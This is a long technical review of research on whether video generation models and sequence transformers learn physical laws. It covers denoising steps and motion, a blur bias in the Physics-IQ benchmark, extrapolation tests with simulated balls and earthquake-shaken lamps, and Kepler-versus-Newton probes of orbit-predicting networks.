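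They explain this with Fourier analysis, which breaks a picture into waves. A wave's magnitude is its strength and its phase is the position of its crests, so movement shows up mainly in the phase. Their measure of phase quality fell by about 18% between step 2 and step 50, while magnitude stayed fairly stable. Blurring the 50-step clip to match the other did not remove the gap.

*Physics in 2-Steps* proposes a remedy called PhaseLock, which makes a clip in two steps and records how its latents change from frame to frame. It then nudges a normal 50-step run towards the same changes. According to the project page, this improved 49 of the 66 Physics-IQ scenes for Wan 2.1 and took only 6% more time. The average gain across models was 6.2 points.

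*What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, November 2026; not the Li and Wang of the basketball study) showed that the Physics-IQ benchmark rewards blur. Physics-IQ compares each generated clip with one recording, but the same experiment can turn out differently when filmed again. Suppose a pendulum swings to −1 or +1 with equal probability. A faithful model also produces each position half the time, so its squared error is 0 when it matches the recording and 4 when it doesn't, or 2 on average. A model that always puts the pendulum at 0, a position that never occurs, has an error of 1 every time, half the faithful model's average.

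In general, for distances of the kind that Physics-IQ uses,

average distance to the recording = K + ½ × average distance between two of the model's own clips,

where K measures how poorly the model's whole range of clips fits the recording. In the pendulum example K is 1 for both models, and the faithful one pays an extra 1 for its variety. Li and Wang's corrected score uses a second generated clip to subtract that extra term. It also replaces squared pixel error with a distance that can tell a blur from a real outcome.

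Two-step clips lowered the corrected score for all five models tested. For the open model CogVideoX, the official score rose from 0.301 to 0.356 while the corrected one fell from 0.737 to 0.607. Its moving regions overlapped slightly more with those in the recording (0.20 instead of 0.17), but the overlap between its own clips nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.47. Standing still also contributed to the official gain, which was concentrated in the 19 scenes where nothing moves for at least half of the recording. The other 47 scenes showed no detectable gain. PhaseLock raised CogVideoX's official score by 0.050 and lowered the corrected one by 0.031.

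Two-step clips look like this because a network's best first prediction from pure noise is the average of everything that might happen, and two large steps leave a lot of that average in the clip. Han's blur control doesn't account for this, because blurring one clip is different from averaging over several outcomes. Early denoising does produce a rough version of the motion, as the elf and the basketball also suggest, but the evidence that this version has better physics than the finished clip is now weak.

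### One pass for the motion, several for the picture

An autoregressive model finishes the earlier frames before it starts a new one, so it can draw on them as well as on noise and the prompt. In *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) converted the smallest Wan 2.1 model into an autoregressive one and recorded its activations while it denoised each frame in 50 steps. Halfway through the 30 layers, the activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 across almost all the steps (1 means that they point in the same direction), so the network was repeating nearly the same work dozens of times.

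High similarity can be misleading, because two sets of activations may share a large constant part and still differ in important ways. Bai and colleagues therefore removed the repeated work. After the first few steps on each frame, their altered model skipped layers 8 to 22, and with a little fine-tuning it still produced the same objects, layout and motion. The deepest layers mostly render the current frame. They attended very little to earlier frames, and when the researchers cut that link completely in the last five layers, another short round of fine-tuning restored the quality.

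The researchers then built a model based on this division. A 25-layer network processes the earlier frames once and produces a summary of what the next frame should contain. A smaller, 10-layer network turns noise into that frame over several denoising steps, using the same summary at each step without taking the other frames as input.

| Model | Frames per second | Delay (s) | VBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
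| Wan 2.1, joint generation | 0.78 | 103 | 84.26 |
| Self Forcing, autoregressive | 8.9 | 0.45 | 84.26 |
| Redesigned model | 11.1 | 0.29 | 84.03 |

On small clips from *Minecraft*, a version trained from scratch took 0.52 seconds per frame, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary autoregressive model, and its quality was slightly better. The separation is imperfect, since activations in the last 10 steps of the original network had a similarity of only about 0.8 with the earlier ones. Bai and colleagues think this may explain the small loss on VBench. VBench rates how clips look and whether they match the prompt, so its scores don't measure whether balls fall at the right speed.

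The design resembles a physics engine, which updates the state first and then draws the picture. Here, too, the motion advances along the frame axis, with one temporal calculation per frame. But the first network receives all the earlier frames, and its summary need not consist of positions and velocities. It could instead describe what usually comes next.

Working in order can improve accuracy, at least in puzzles. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained video models to generate a solution one segment at a time and stop when it was complete. This raised the success rate by 48.2 percentage points over generating all the segments together, though some of the gain may come from the freedom to choose the length. Concentrating the training on the noisiest denoising steps, where the next move is not yet visible, added 37 points. However, a model that works in order can't take back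 a bad move. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (Qian, Chi and colleagues, 2026) had its model sketch the whole clip before filling in the frames. Its success rate on six kinds of puzzle was 60%, compared with 34% for ordinary autoregressive generation.

### Out of order, but not necessarily wrong

In joint generation, the whole path of a ball or an elf takes shape within the same few denoising steps, so these steps don't act as time steps, and *Demystifying Video Reasoning* is right to reject a simple frame-by-frame account. But a model can work out the whole path together without using a heuristic. The school formula for a falling ball gives its exact height at every moment at once. The parallel method that Gonzalez and colleagues analysed also ignores time order, since it corrects a guess at the whole trajectory. If a video model worked this way, decoding it partway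 through would show a complete but faulty path that improved from one guess to the next.

The failed basketball clip suggests that the small Wan model does something cruder. Under the parallel method, the ball in slice 14 would move only if its position broke the law of falling, given the slices just before it. In the clip, it moved close to a ball that had already settled at the wrong height. Keeping objects close to where they are in other frames is a heuristic that works for most objects in most footage but not for a falling ball. However, the same model produced a correct fall when it started from different noise, and the study doesn't establish what calculation produced it.

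The model could also work out the motion in small updates from layer to layer. The five passes in which the basketball's path took shape contain 150 layers in sequence, more than twice the 64 updates in the simulated 2-metre drop. The theorem on denoising steps gives reason to doubt that a trained model would use all 150 layers as one long chain, but a chain within a single pass could still cover part of the fall. To look for one, researchers could check whether the start of the fall settles in earlier layers than the landing does. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* swapped the activations of a single middle layer between two scenes, which changed the object the model picked out, such as to a cat instead of a bicycle. Neither object was falling, so these experiments did not test for such a chain.

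## Trained on a known law, does a video model learn the law or copy examples?

Outsiders can't check what a released video model trained on, so Kang and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on simulated clips. That way they knew the law behind every clip and which sizes and speeds the training set covered. In 2024 they concluded that video models imitate the closest training example instead of learning general rules. In 2026 a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology studied lamps swinging in an earthquake and came close to the opposite conclusion.

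### Balls at untrained speeds

The simulated world was a flat square 10 units wide. Each clip had 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart, and showed one of three events: a ball moving sideways at constant speed, a ball thrown sideways and falling under gravity, or two balls colliding head-on without losing energy. For each event, Kang and colleagues trained joint-generation models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. The training balls had speeds of 1 to 4 units per second and radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units. The tests also included speeds below 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6, and radii as small as 0.3 or as large as 2.

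To score a clip, the researchers located each ball from its coloured pixels, worked out its speed in every frame and averaged the difference from the correct speed. Even the simulator's own clips have an error of 0.010 on this measure, because pixels give a ball's position only roughly. These are the errors for the simplest event, where the ball just has to keep going at the same speed:

| Source of the clips | Error inside the training range | Error outside it |
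|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Model with 310 million parameters | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Model with 90 million parameters | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

Scaling reduced the model's error within the training range. The smallest model with the fewest clips had an error of 0.022, and the 310-million-parameter model with the most clips nearly matched the simulator. But scaling did not usefully reduce errors outside that range. The 90-million-parameter model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as the training set grew a hundredfold, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better. Starting from Stable Video Diffusion, an open model already trained on internet video, didn't help either. For collisions, giving the model the starting state as numbers made its errors outside the range slightly worse, and giving it as text made them much worse.

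The models did far better with gaps inside the training range. When the training speeds were only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, and the opening frames showed a speed in between, the model still tended to make the ball either slow or fast, but with a narrower gap it got most of the missing speeds right. For collisions, the researchers left out square blocks of speed combinations for the two balls. Errors stayed small in blocks surrounded by training data and grew large beyond the outer edge of the range. The program that averages two recorded falls would behave much the same way, since it has examples on either side of a gap but none past the end of the range.

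### A ball that turns round

Kang and colleagues trained a model only on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4. When given a slower ball, the model tended to speed it up. They trained another model on the same clips plus their mirror images, so that balls moved in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, this model sometimes reversed its direction immediately after the three opening frames, which no law of motion allows.

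The researchers suggest that a mirrored clip was the closest match the model could find. This is odd if closeness means similar velocity, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. But the slow ball moves less than three pixels during the opening frames, so its direction may have been hard to detect.

Alternatively, the model may have partly ignored an input unlike those in its training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Katie Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on eight image or text datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions usually drifted towards one fixed answer, close to the best answer a network could give without using its input. A video model that ignored the ball's velocity would draw one at random from those in training, many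 of which point left if the training set includes mirrored clips. If the training speeds had a gap between slow and fast, the model would likewise produce slow or fast balls. Testing speeds just inside each edge of the gap could separate the two explanations. If the model copies the nearest case, balls just above the slow range should reliably come out slow, and balls just below the fast range should reliably come out fast. If it draws at random, there should be a mixture at both edges.

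In a further set of tests, the researchers trained models on two kinds of object that differed in two ways, such as red balls and blue squares, and then showed them the missing combinations. In all 1,400 tests, the models kept the colour and changed the shape to match the training examples, so a blue ball became a blue square and a red square became a red ball. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, the models kept the colour and changed the size. Comparisons between pairs of properties showed that the models tended to preserve whichever came first in the order colour, size, velocity, shape, and to alter the other. The changes disappeared when the training set had only one colour, so the conflict between properties had caused them.

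A physicist would rank velocity first and colour last, but Kang and colleagues think the model's order reflects how many pixels each property affects. Changing a ball's colour alters every pixel of it, while turning it into a square mostly alters the corners. They tested this by replacing the red square with a red ring, since filling in a ring to make a ball changes many more pixels than rounding off a square. Colour then no longer consistently took priority, and the ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. The original order held with the autoencoder from another video model, CogVideo, so it wasn't specific to one compression method.

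### New combinations of familiar objects

Most everyday scenes are unfamiliar only in how they combine familiar things. To test this, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a two-dimensional puzzle simulator in which balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. They kept 10 combinations for testing and asked 10 people to judge whether the generated clips obeyed physics.

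| Combinations in training | Training clips | Abnormal clips, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

For combinations in the training set, people judged only 2% or 3% of clips abnormal. When a smaller model was trained on all 60 combinations, 24% of its clips of new combinations were abnormal, so model size mattered too. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the number of clips. They're probably right, but this experiment can't separate the two effects because it increased both together.

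The models could also combine events they had seen separately. One model was trained on some clips of two balls colliding and others of a red ball bouncing off a wall. Given two balls that collided near the wall, it correctly showed the collision and then a bounce. But when no bounce in training had included a red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. In the PHYRE clips, rigid bars broke on contact and healed again, and a jar hung in the air. The models seem to have learned pieces of events that they could put together in new orders, which is more than copying whole clips but less than applying a law to any objects present.

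### Lamps in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, started from six large pretrained models, including Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small number of added weights on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. The shaking came from real earthquake records, passed through models of 15 buildings. Training used only the ordinary flow-matching loss, with no term for the laws of motion. Before this training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

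The lamp and its rod swing as one rigid pendulum, whose angle θ from the vertical follows

θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ.

Here θ′ is how fast the angle changes and θ″ is how fast that rate changes. L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period, ω² is g/L, and ζ is a small damping constant, 0.005. The ceiling's sideways position is u, so u″ is its acceleration. Gravity pulls the lamp back towards the vertical, friction slows it slightly and the moving ceiling drives it.

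A video model could get most of the motion right without following the whole law, so the researchers divided it into three tiers of increasing difficulty.

Tier 1 covers small swings, for which sin θ is almost equal to θ and the equation becomes linear. The lamp should follow slow shaking, swing most when the shaking matches its natural frequency, and hardly move when the shaking is fast. All six models reproduced this, with errors between 0.1% and 6% at the natural frequency.

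In tier 2 the lamp has to stay on a circle, because its rod is rigid. If it is at distance D from the pivot and has swung sideways by x, it must rise by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D.

The ceiling moves only horizontally, so nothing in the input specifies this rise. Five models got it roughly right. SANA-Video 2.0 had the right rhythm but strayed too far from the circle in swings of 10 to 30 degrees.

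Tier 3 concerns large swings. Since sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls a lamp back less strongly than the linear equation predicts, and the period gets longer:

T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + …),

where θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians, and T₀ is the period of a tiny swing. From 10 to 60 degrees, the period lengthens by 7.1%. For a lamp with L of 1.13 metres, that puts the larger swing more than a third of a cycle behind the smaller one after 12 seconds.

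To test tier 3, the team turned off the shaking, gave each model two seconds of a correct swing and let it continue. The correct period is longer than a linear pendulum's, and five models produced periods closer to the correct one. Their typical lengthening ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct amount. The lengthening shrank only a little when the team replaced the opening two seconds with a linear pendulum's swing ending in the same frame, so the models hadn't simply continued the opening's rhythm.

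This nonlinear effect made up just 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos, which the paper calls remarkable. The effect was larger than that figure suggests, because 0.74% of the squared displacement corresponds to about 9% of the displacement itself. Most of the effect came from the 1% of two-second stretches in which the lamp swung beyond 45 degrees. If each 12-second video supplied six stretches, the training videos contained about 300 examples of large swings. The tests at 45 and 60 degrees were therefore unusual but probably not far outside the training range.

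### What copying can't explain

Another result from Li and colleagues is harder to explain by copying. In 24 unseen cases, they halved, switched or stopped the earthquake midway, producing 63 edited versions. No earthquake in training changed like that. A model passed if its error in predicting the change in the lamp's motion was less than half the size of the true change. Wan passed 60 of the 63, four other models passed between 53 and 63, and SANA passed 27. A program that replayed whole training clips would have failed nearly all of them.

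The lamps in training had equivalent lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. The team tested the models on lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres and calculated the length implied by each generated swing. A model that copied the nearest training lamp would have produced swings matching 0.81 or 1.51 metres. The swings from the models Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios always matched lengths below 0.81 metres for the shorter lamp and above 1.51 metres for the longer one. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away.

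The models also inferred the period from the picture. Each received the lamp's length as a number, but when the number was wrong, the lamp's swing mostly matched its appearance instead. Every training video had a single lamp, yet when the three best models generated clips with two or three lamps of different lengths under one ceiling, each lamp swung at its own rate. When Wan animated a photograph of a real lamp, the period was close to the one the lamp's geometry implies.

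Li and colleagues call a law "learned" if the generated motion obeys it in new cases, however the network calculates that motion. By that definition, the models learned a good deal of the pendulum law. But a network could meet the definition by using a formula, a small-step simulation or a flexible rule that happens to work slightly beyond its training range.

### Frozen lamps and missed impacts

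HunyuanVideo generated a correct swing for a lamp released from 60 degrees when it was first given two seconds of motion. Given only a still image of the lamp at the same angle, it left the lamp motionless in the air in every attempt. Helios did the same. Other models made the swing too small or gave it the wrong period. Only Wan reproduced the longer period of a wide swing from a single frame, in three of four sets of runs with different noise. From 10 and 20 degrees, where the lamp is close to its usual starting position, all six models almost always made it swing.

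Li and colleagues explain this by separating the law from the state. A pendulum's next move depends on its angle and speed, and a single picture doesn't show speed. On their account, HunyuanVideo has learned the law but can't tell that a lamp in an unfamiliar position is at rest and about to fall. That may be right, but the model may instead have learned that moving lamps keep swinging and still objects stay still. That rule would work for nearly all the training videos, which begin with the lamp at rest, though it wouldn't explain why large swings take longer. A proper simulator would start the lamp falling whenever it was at 60 degrees with no speed, so HunyuanVideo at least doesn't apply the law to every state it can draw.

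The model also handled sudden events poorly. The team trained a version of Wan on three systems together: the hanging lamp, a double pendulum and a block that rocks on its base. When a rocking block hits the floor, it abruptly loses some of its rotational speed. The generated blocks lost only about 31% as much speed as they should have. The autoencoder preserved the drop when it compressed and restored correct videos, so the fault was in the generation. Neither adding denoising steps nor supplying the correct preceding two seconds fixed it. The researchers suggest that an impact is too brief to influence training much, whereas the slower swing of a lamp at large angles affects every cycle.

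A related difficulty appeared on *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical laws in video, where models did worse on clips in which the outcome of one law became the starting point for another than on clips involving only one law. This is weaker evidence that models have trouble passing the state from one event to the next, because a clip with several events also gives them more chances to go wrong.

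### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly small, trained from scratch | Six large pretrained models with small additions |
| Training clips | 30,000 to 3 million | 5,206 |
| Tests beyond the range | Speeds up to 50% higher, radii less than half the smallest | Lengths 14% to 17% away |
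| Information supplied | Three frames | Ceiling motion, and either one frame or two seconds of video |
| Main measure | Error in speed | Whether each part of the law appears in the motion |

Pretraining made a clear difference in the lamp study. The Harbin team trained two smaller networks on the same videos without a pretrained generator. On ordinary cases their error was about half of Wan's, and they reproduced the longer period when given two seconds of motion. But when given only a single picture of a lamp released from a large angle, they failed to keep the lamp's shape. Of the 36 swings whose lengths should have been beyond the training range, only 14 to 18 were, compared with all 36 for Wan. Shown three lamps, both networks merged them into one in the middle of the frame, where the lamp had been in every training video. This closely resembles the behaviour Kang and colleagues found.

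Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Video Diffusion was also pretrained and still failed on the balls. It was an older model, and Kang and colleagues point out that plain moving discs look nothing like internet footage. They also fine-tuned it for 300,000 steps, which may have overwritten useful knowledge, whereas Li and colleagues left the original weights unchanged. As far as published work shows, nobody has tested that guess by training Wan on the balls while leaving its original weights unchanged.

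The difference in test range probably matters more than the headline conclusions suggest. A pendulum's period varies with the square root of its length, so the extreme lamps had periods only 7% or 8% outside the training range. A speed of 6 is 50% above the training maximum of 4. A model that had learned a smooth approximation to the law could pass the pendulum test and fail the speed test. Testing whether Wan has learned something better than an approximation would require lamps several metres long, or a lamp swinging under Martian gravity.

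Missing information is a less convincing explanation for the failures with balls, because three frames were enough to work out each ball's velocity, and supplying numbers didn't help. With lamps, though, every model's error grew about tenfold when the researchers froze the preceding two seconds at their last frame, which kept the lamp's position but removed its motion.

### Two denoising steps for 48 frames

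Li and colleagues generated each 12-second video in six two-second windows. The first window started from a picture, and each later one started from the window before it. The model generated each 48-frame window in only two denoising steps.

More sampling steps made the motion less accurate. In a version of Wan trained for several noise levels, the squared error was 1.1 to 1.5 times the estimated error due to what the inputs leave undetermined when the model used one to three steps, and 2.0 to 2.4 times when it used four to 40. The earthquake and the preceding motion almost fix where the lamp will go, so there is nearly one correct video. A good network's first guess is close to it, and further sampling mostly adds random variation. This agrees with the theorem that an accurate diffusion model has to do all the computation in its first pass.

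So denoising steps can't be standing in for frames here, since two passes produced 48 of them. It doesn't follow that the network skips time steps, because a chain of, say, twenty updates of a tenth of a second could still run through the layers of one pass. But there is also a quicker method. For small swings the equation is linear, so the angle at any moment is a weighted sum of the starting angle, the starting speed and every push from the ceiling so far:

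θ(t) = a(t) θ(0) + b(t) θ′(0) − Σ w(t − s) u″(s).

The weights a, b and w depend only on the lamp. A network could compute this sum for all 48 frames in parallel and then make a modest correction for large swings. The lamp study compared videos with the equation and didn't look for either calculation inside the models.

The model does work in order from one window to the next, advancing two seconds, or roughly one swing, at a time. Errors accumulate across windows. Replacing the model's own preceding frames with correct ones removed 61% to 76% of the sideways error in later windows. When the model used shorter strides, keeping only some of each window's 48 frames before starting the next, the lamps lost energy faster, up to twice as fast for Wan and five times as fast for the version trained on three systems.

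Li and colleagues compare this to a numerical simulator, whose damping can depend on its time step. The comparison is a useful warning, but artificial damping in an ordinary simulator shrinks as the steps get smaller, whereas here it grew. This may be because the swing shrinks a little each time the model has to recover the lamp's motion from its own finished frames, which happens more often with shorter strides.

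### Why a one-line law can be hard to learn

Kang and colleagues used video models with up to 456 million parameters and couldn't get a ball to keep an unfamiliar speed. This is puzzling if training favours simple explanations, because the law that a ball keeps its speed is much simpler than a store of examples. The law is also much simpler than English grammar, yet a language model with fewer than ten million parameters can write grammatical English.

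The training clips did not penalise the wrong rule, which partly explains why the model learned it. The 310-million-parameter model's error inside the training range was 0.012, and a perfect model would have scored 0.010. A rule that worked for speeds from 1 to 4 but failed at 6 was therefore almost as good as the law on the clips used for training. Text is different because nearly every sentence is a new combination of words, so a model gains little from storing whole sentences. The PHYRE results fit this explanation, since abnormal clips became much rarer as the training set covered more combinations.

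Training also penalizes small errors in motion very little. In the ball videos, a ball of radius 1 covers about 515 of the 16,384 pixels in a frame, and drawing it one pixel too far changes only about 50 of them. In real footage, the model has far more detail to predict besides motion. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the information in a dataset is structure that a network with limited computing power can learn. In a large set of small pictures, over 99% of the information was detail that their networks couldn't predict, such as exact pixel values. By their estimates, text contains more learnable structure than images or video.

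A law can also be simple to write down but awkward for a network to represent. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of a sum of such units is made of straight pieces. Suppose such a network learns to predict how far a ball has fallen, using examples that last up to 0.64 seconds. It can fit the curve ½gt² closely with short pieces, but after the last bend it continues in a straight line. At one second it predicts a fall of about 4.27 metres, while the true distance is 4.91. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, point out that for such a network the simplest function that fits the examples isn't the true one. When they replaced some of the units with ones that square their input or pass it through unchanged, networks extrapolated curves much better. The same change reduced a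 transformer's errors on thrown and colliding balls with speeds and sizes not seen in training, though these were small experiments on predicting motion.

The same paper offers a reason why pretraining might help. It proves that for a single task, going directly from input to answer is never more complex than first recovering the underlying quantities, such as position and velocity. With many tasks, recovering those quantities once and reusing them can be simpler overall. The proof uses a specific measure of complexity, applies to inputs made of bits, and assumes that training finds the least complex solution. If something similar holds for video, a model trained on cars, waves and people is more likely to represent velocity separately than one trained only on bouncing discs.

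Running the law may also take more computation than a network has. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a later row of Rule 54, a cellular automaton with a short rule and complicated moving patterns. Some transformers had to predict the later row directly, while others wrote out the rows in between first. With little computation, the direct ones did better, apparently by learning how the patterns travel and collide. Past a certain amount, the ones that wrote out each row suddenly did better, probably because they had found the short rule and were applying it. The researchers inferred this from how well the networks predicted and how much information they had absorbed, without examining the networks' internal calculations. They think the basic laws of physics could in principle replace much of what models learn from natural data, but only with far more computation than anyone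 could supply.

That can't explain why a model fails to keep a ball moving at constant speed, which takes hardly any computation. For such simple events, the design of the network seems to matter more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, built step-by-step simulation into a small video model and tested it on five kinds of motion in the same ball simulator. The model turns each frame into a short list of positions and widths, s. From three opening frames it measures their velocity v and acceleration a, and then repeats, in simplified form,

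a ← a + f(v, s), then v ← v + a, then s ← s + v.

Only f, the change in acceleration, comes from training. A decoder then draws each frame by shifting the last opening frame to match.

When a single model had to learn all five kinds of motion, an ordinary diffusion model's position error rose from 0.086 inside the training range to 0.592 outside it. The model with built-in steps had 26 times fewer parameters, and its error rose only from 0.050 to 0.068. After training only on red balls moving right, the model with built-in steps could also move a blue square left. Without those steps, the network had to predict the next change in s directly, and its error was 0.494 even inside the training range.

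The comparison shows that the clips contained enough information to generalise from, but the ordinary model didn't learn to do so. It doesn't show that a network discovered the law of inertia, because the right value of f is zero for a ball moving at constant speed or falling under constant gravity, so the designers had already supplied the answer. Bouncing balls are a better test, because f has to produce a sudden change at the floor. Outside the training range, the error for bouncing balls rose from 0.063 to 0.107, compared with a rise from 0.101 to 0.780 for the diffusion model. *Learning How the World Evolves* covers only one or two simple objects at a time, and a few positions and widths may not be enough to describe a richer scene.

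## Does a network that predicts orbits compute forces or fit curves?

The networks in this section predict coordinates, not video. Each one receives a planet's past positions as pairs of numbers and outputs the next pair. Physicists have known two distinct ways to calculate that next position since the seventeenth century, so researchers can look for signs of each method. This is much harder with a model that also has to generate images.

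### Two routes to the same planet

Isaac Newton's route goes through the force. The sun attracts a planet with

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Take a planet that orbits the sun once a year on an ellipse. Half the ellipse's long diameter, a, is 1 astronomical unit (AU), roughly the distance from Earth to the sun. Its eccentricity e, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long thin ellipse, is 0.5. At its closest approach the planet is 0.5 AU from the sun and moves at 51.6 kilometres per second, and in one day gravity adds about 2 kilometres per second towards the sun. A simulator with a time step of one day moves the planet 4.5 million kilometres along, adjusts its velocity, works out the force at the new position and repeats. It needs 91 updates to cover a quarter of a year.

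Johannes Kepler worked from the shape of the orbit, decades before Newton published the law of gravity. In Kepler's method, the time t since closest approach, as a share of the full period P, gives an angle M = 2πt/P. A second angle, E, then follows from

M = E − e sin E,

and E gives the planet's position relative to the sun:

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E.

After a quarter of a year M is π/2, or 1.571. No simple formula gives E, but one can start by guessing that E equals M, calculate M + e sin E, use the result as the next guess and repeat. The guesses are 1.571, 2.071, 2.010, 2.023, 2.020 and 2.021, so E ≈ 2.02. That puts the planet at x = −0.935 and y = 0.780 AU, which is 1.22 AU from the sun and 140 degrees round from its closest approach. It is past the 90 degrees it would have reached on a circular orbit because it moves fastest near the sun.

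The simulator needs 3,744 daily updates in total to find the planet ten years after that. Kepler's method, which is an exact shortcut for one planet and one sun, still takes five rounds of guessing, because complete turns can be subtracted from M without changing the planet's position.

If a second planet is heavy and close enough to matter, the shortcut fails. The first planet no longer stays on one ellipse, so there is no fixed a and e to put into the equation. The simulator just needs one more force in each update. Nobody knows a practical formula for three bodies in general, and their motion is often chaotic.

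### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million invented solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. Each system had one sun and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network had to predict which bin came next.

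The network's predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming the planet stays where it is.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They took five samples of 1,000 predictions each and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit each sample.

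| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^{m₂})) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that copies the two most similar cases. The search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times.

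A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions in the table, so Vafa and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

The network computes a single function, so five unrelated formulas more likely mean that no simple formula fits its predictions and that each formula reflects chance features of its sample. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning did not produce an inverse-square law.

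Their more general test, which they call the inductive bias probe, used 100 invented tasks, each with 100 examples, whose answers were weighted sums of the true masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task. For any two inputs x and x′, they then calculated

I(x, x′) = −average over the copies of (prediction for x − prediction for x′)².

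This number is close to zero if the copies treat the two inputs alike and very negative if they don't. The researchers compared it with the same number for an "oracle" that learned the tasks directly from the true state. The transformer matched the oracle poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The probe gave a milder result for a character that moves along a row of five squares, much like the one in the section on shortcuts. All the networks tested had learned to predict only legal moves. The transformer scored 0.48 out of 1 for treating alike the move sequences that end on the same square, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned other networks to reconstruct the board in the game Othello. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the same legal next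 moves as the real ones, so the networks had kept roughly the information they needed to predict the next move.

The network never needed to compute a force to predict a planet's next position. Vafa and colleagues generated the training orbits by solving Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pulls on each other, so an ellipse gave the right answer for every sequence in the training set.

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give an even simpler example of data that can't identify a law. Suppose one force weakens with the square of the distance and another grows in proportion to distance, like a spring, and both have strength 1 at radius 1. An object circling at radius 1 with speed 1 follows the same path under either force, so a perfect recording of any length fits both. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because its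 initial acceleration would be 1/4 under the first force and 2 under the spring. The elongated orbits in Vafa and colleagues' data would also rule out the spring. But Kepler's method gives the same positions as Newton's law for a lone planet, so no orbit of such a planet can rule it out.

### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the transformer had not learned the force and changed three things about how such networks train. (Ziming Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of the papers on automata and serial depth.)

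They began with the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so two neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as two distant ones. In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could read a bin's coordinate from its list with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In small experiments on sine waves, the error of this internal map followed

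1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues call a poor spatial map a "deal breaker" because the network needs distances to compute gravity. But the same network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have recovered much of the spatial information that the linear probe missed.

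Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map, but it lets small errors build up. The generated planets often crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training while still training the networks to predict the correct next position. With moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1, for orbits with a semi-major axis between 0.5 and 2), the networks could continue an orbit for 50 steps. At their best settings, they beat the networks that used bins at every training set size.

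Finally, Liu and colleagues trained networks that differed in context length, the number of past positions a network can use. They then used linear probes to look for two groups of quantities. One group was the strength and components of the force. The other described the ellipse, including its two axes and a vector that points along its long axis.

| Quantities | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
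|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew between these extremes, the force became steadily harder to read and the ellipse became easier to read. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a "Newtonian" network and a long context produces a "Keplerian" one.

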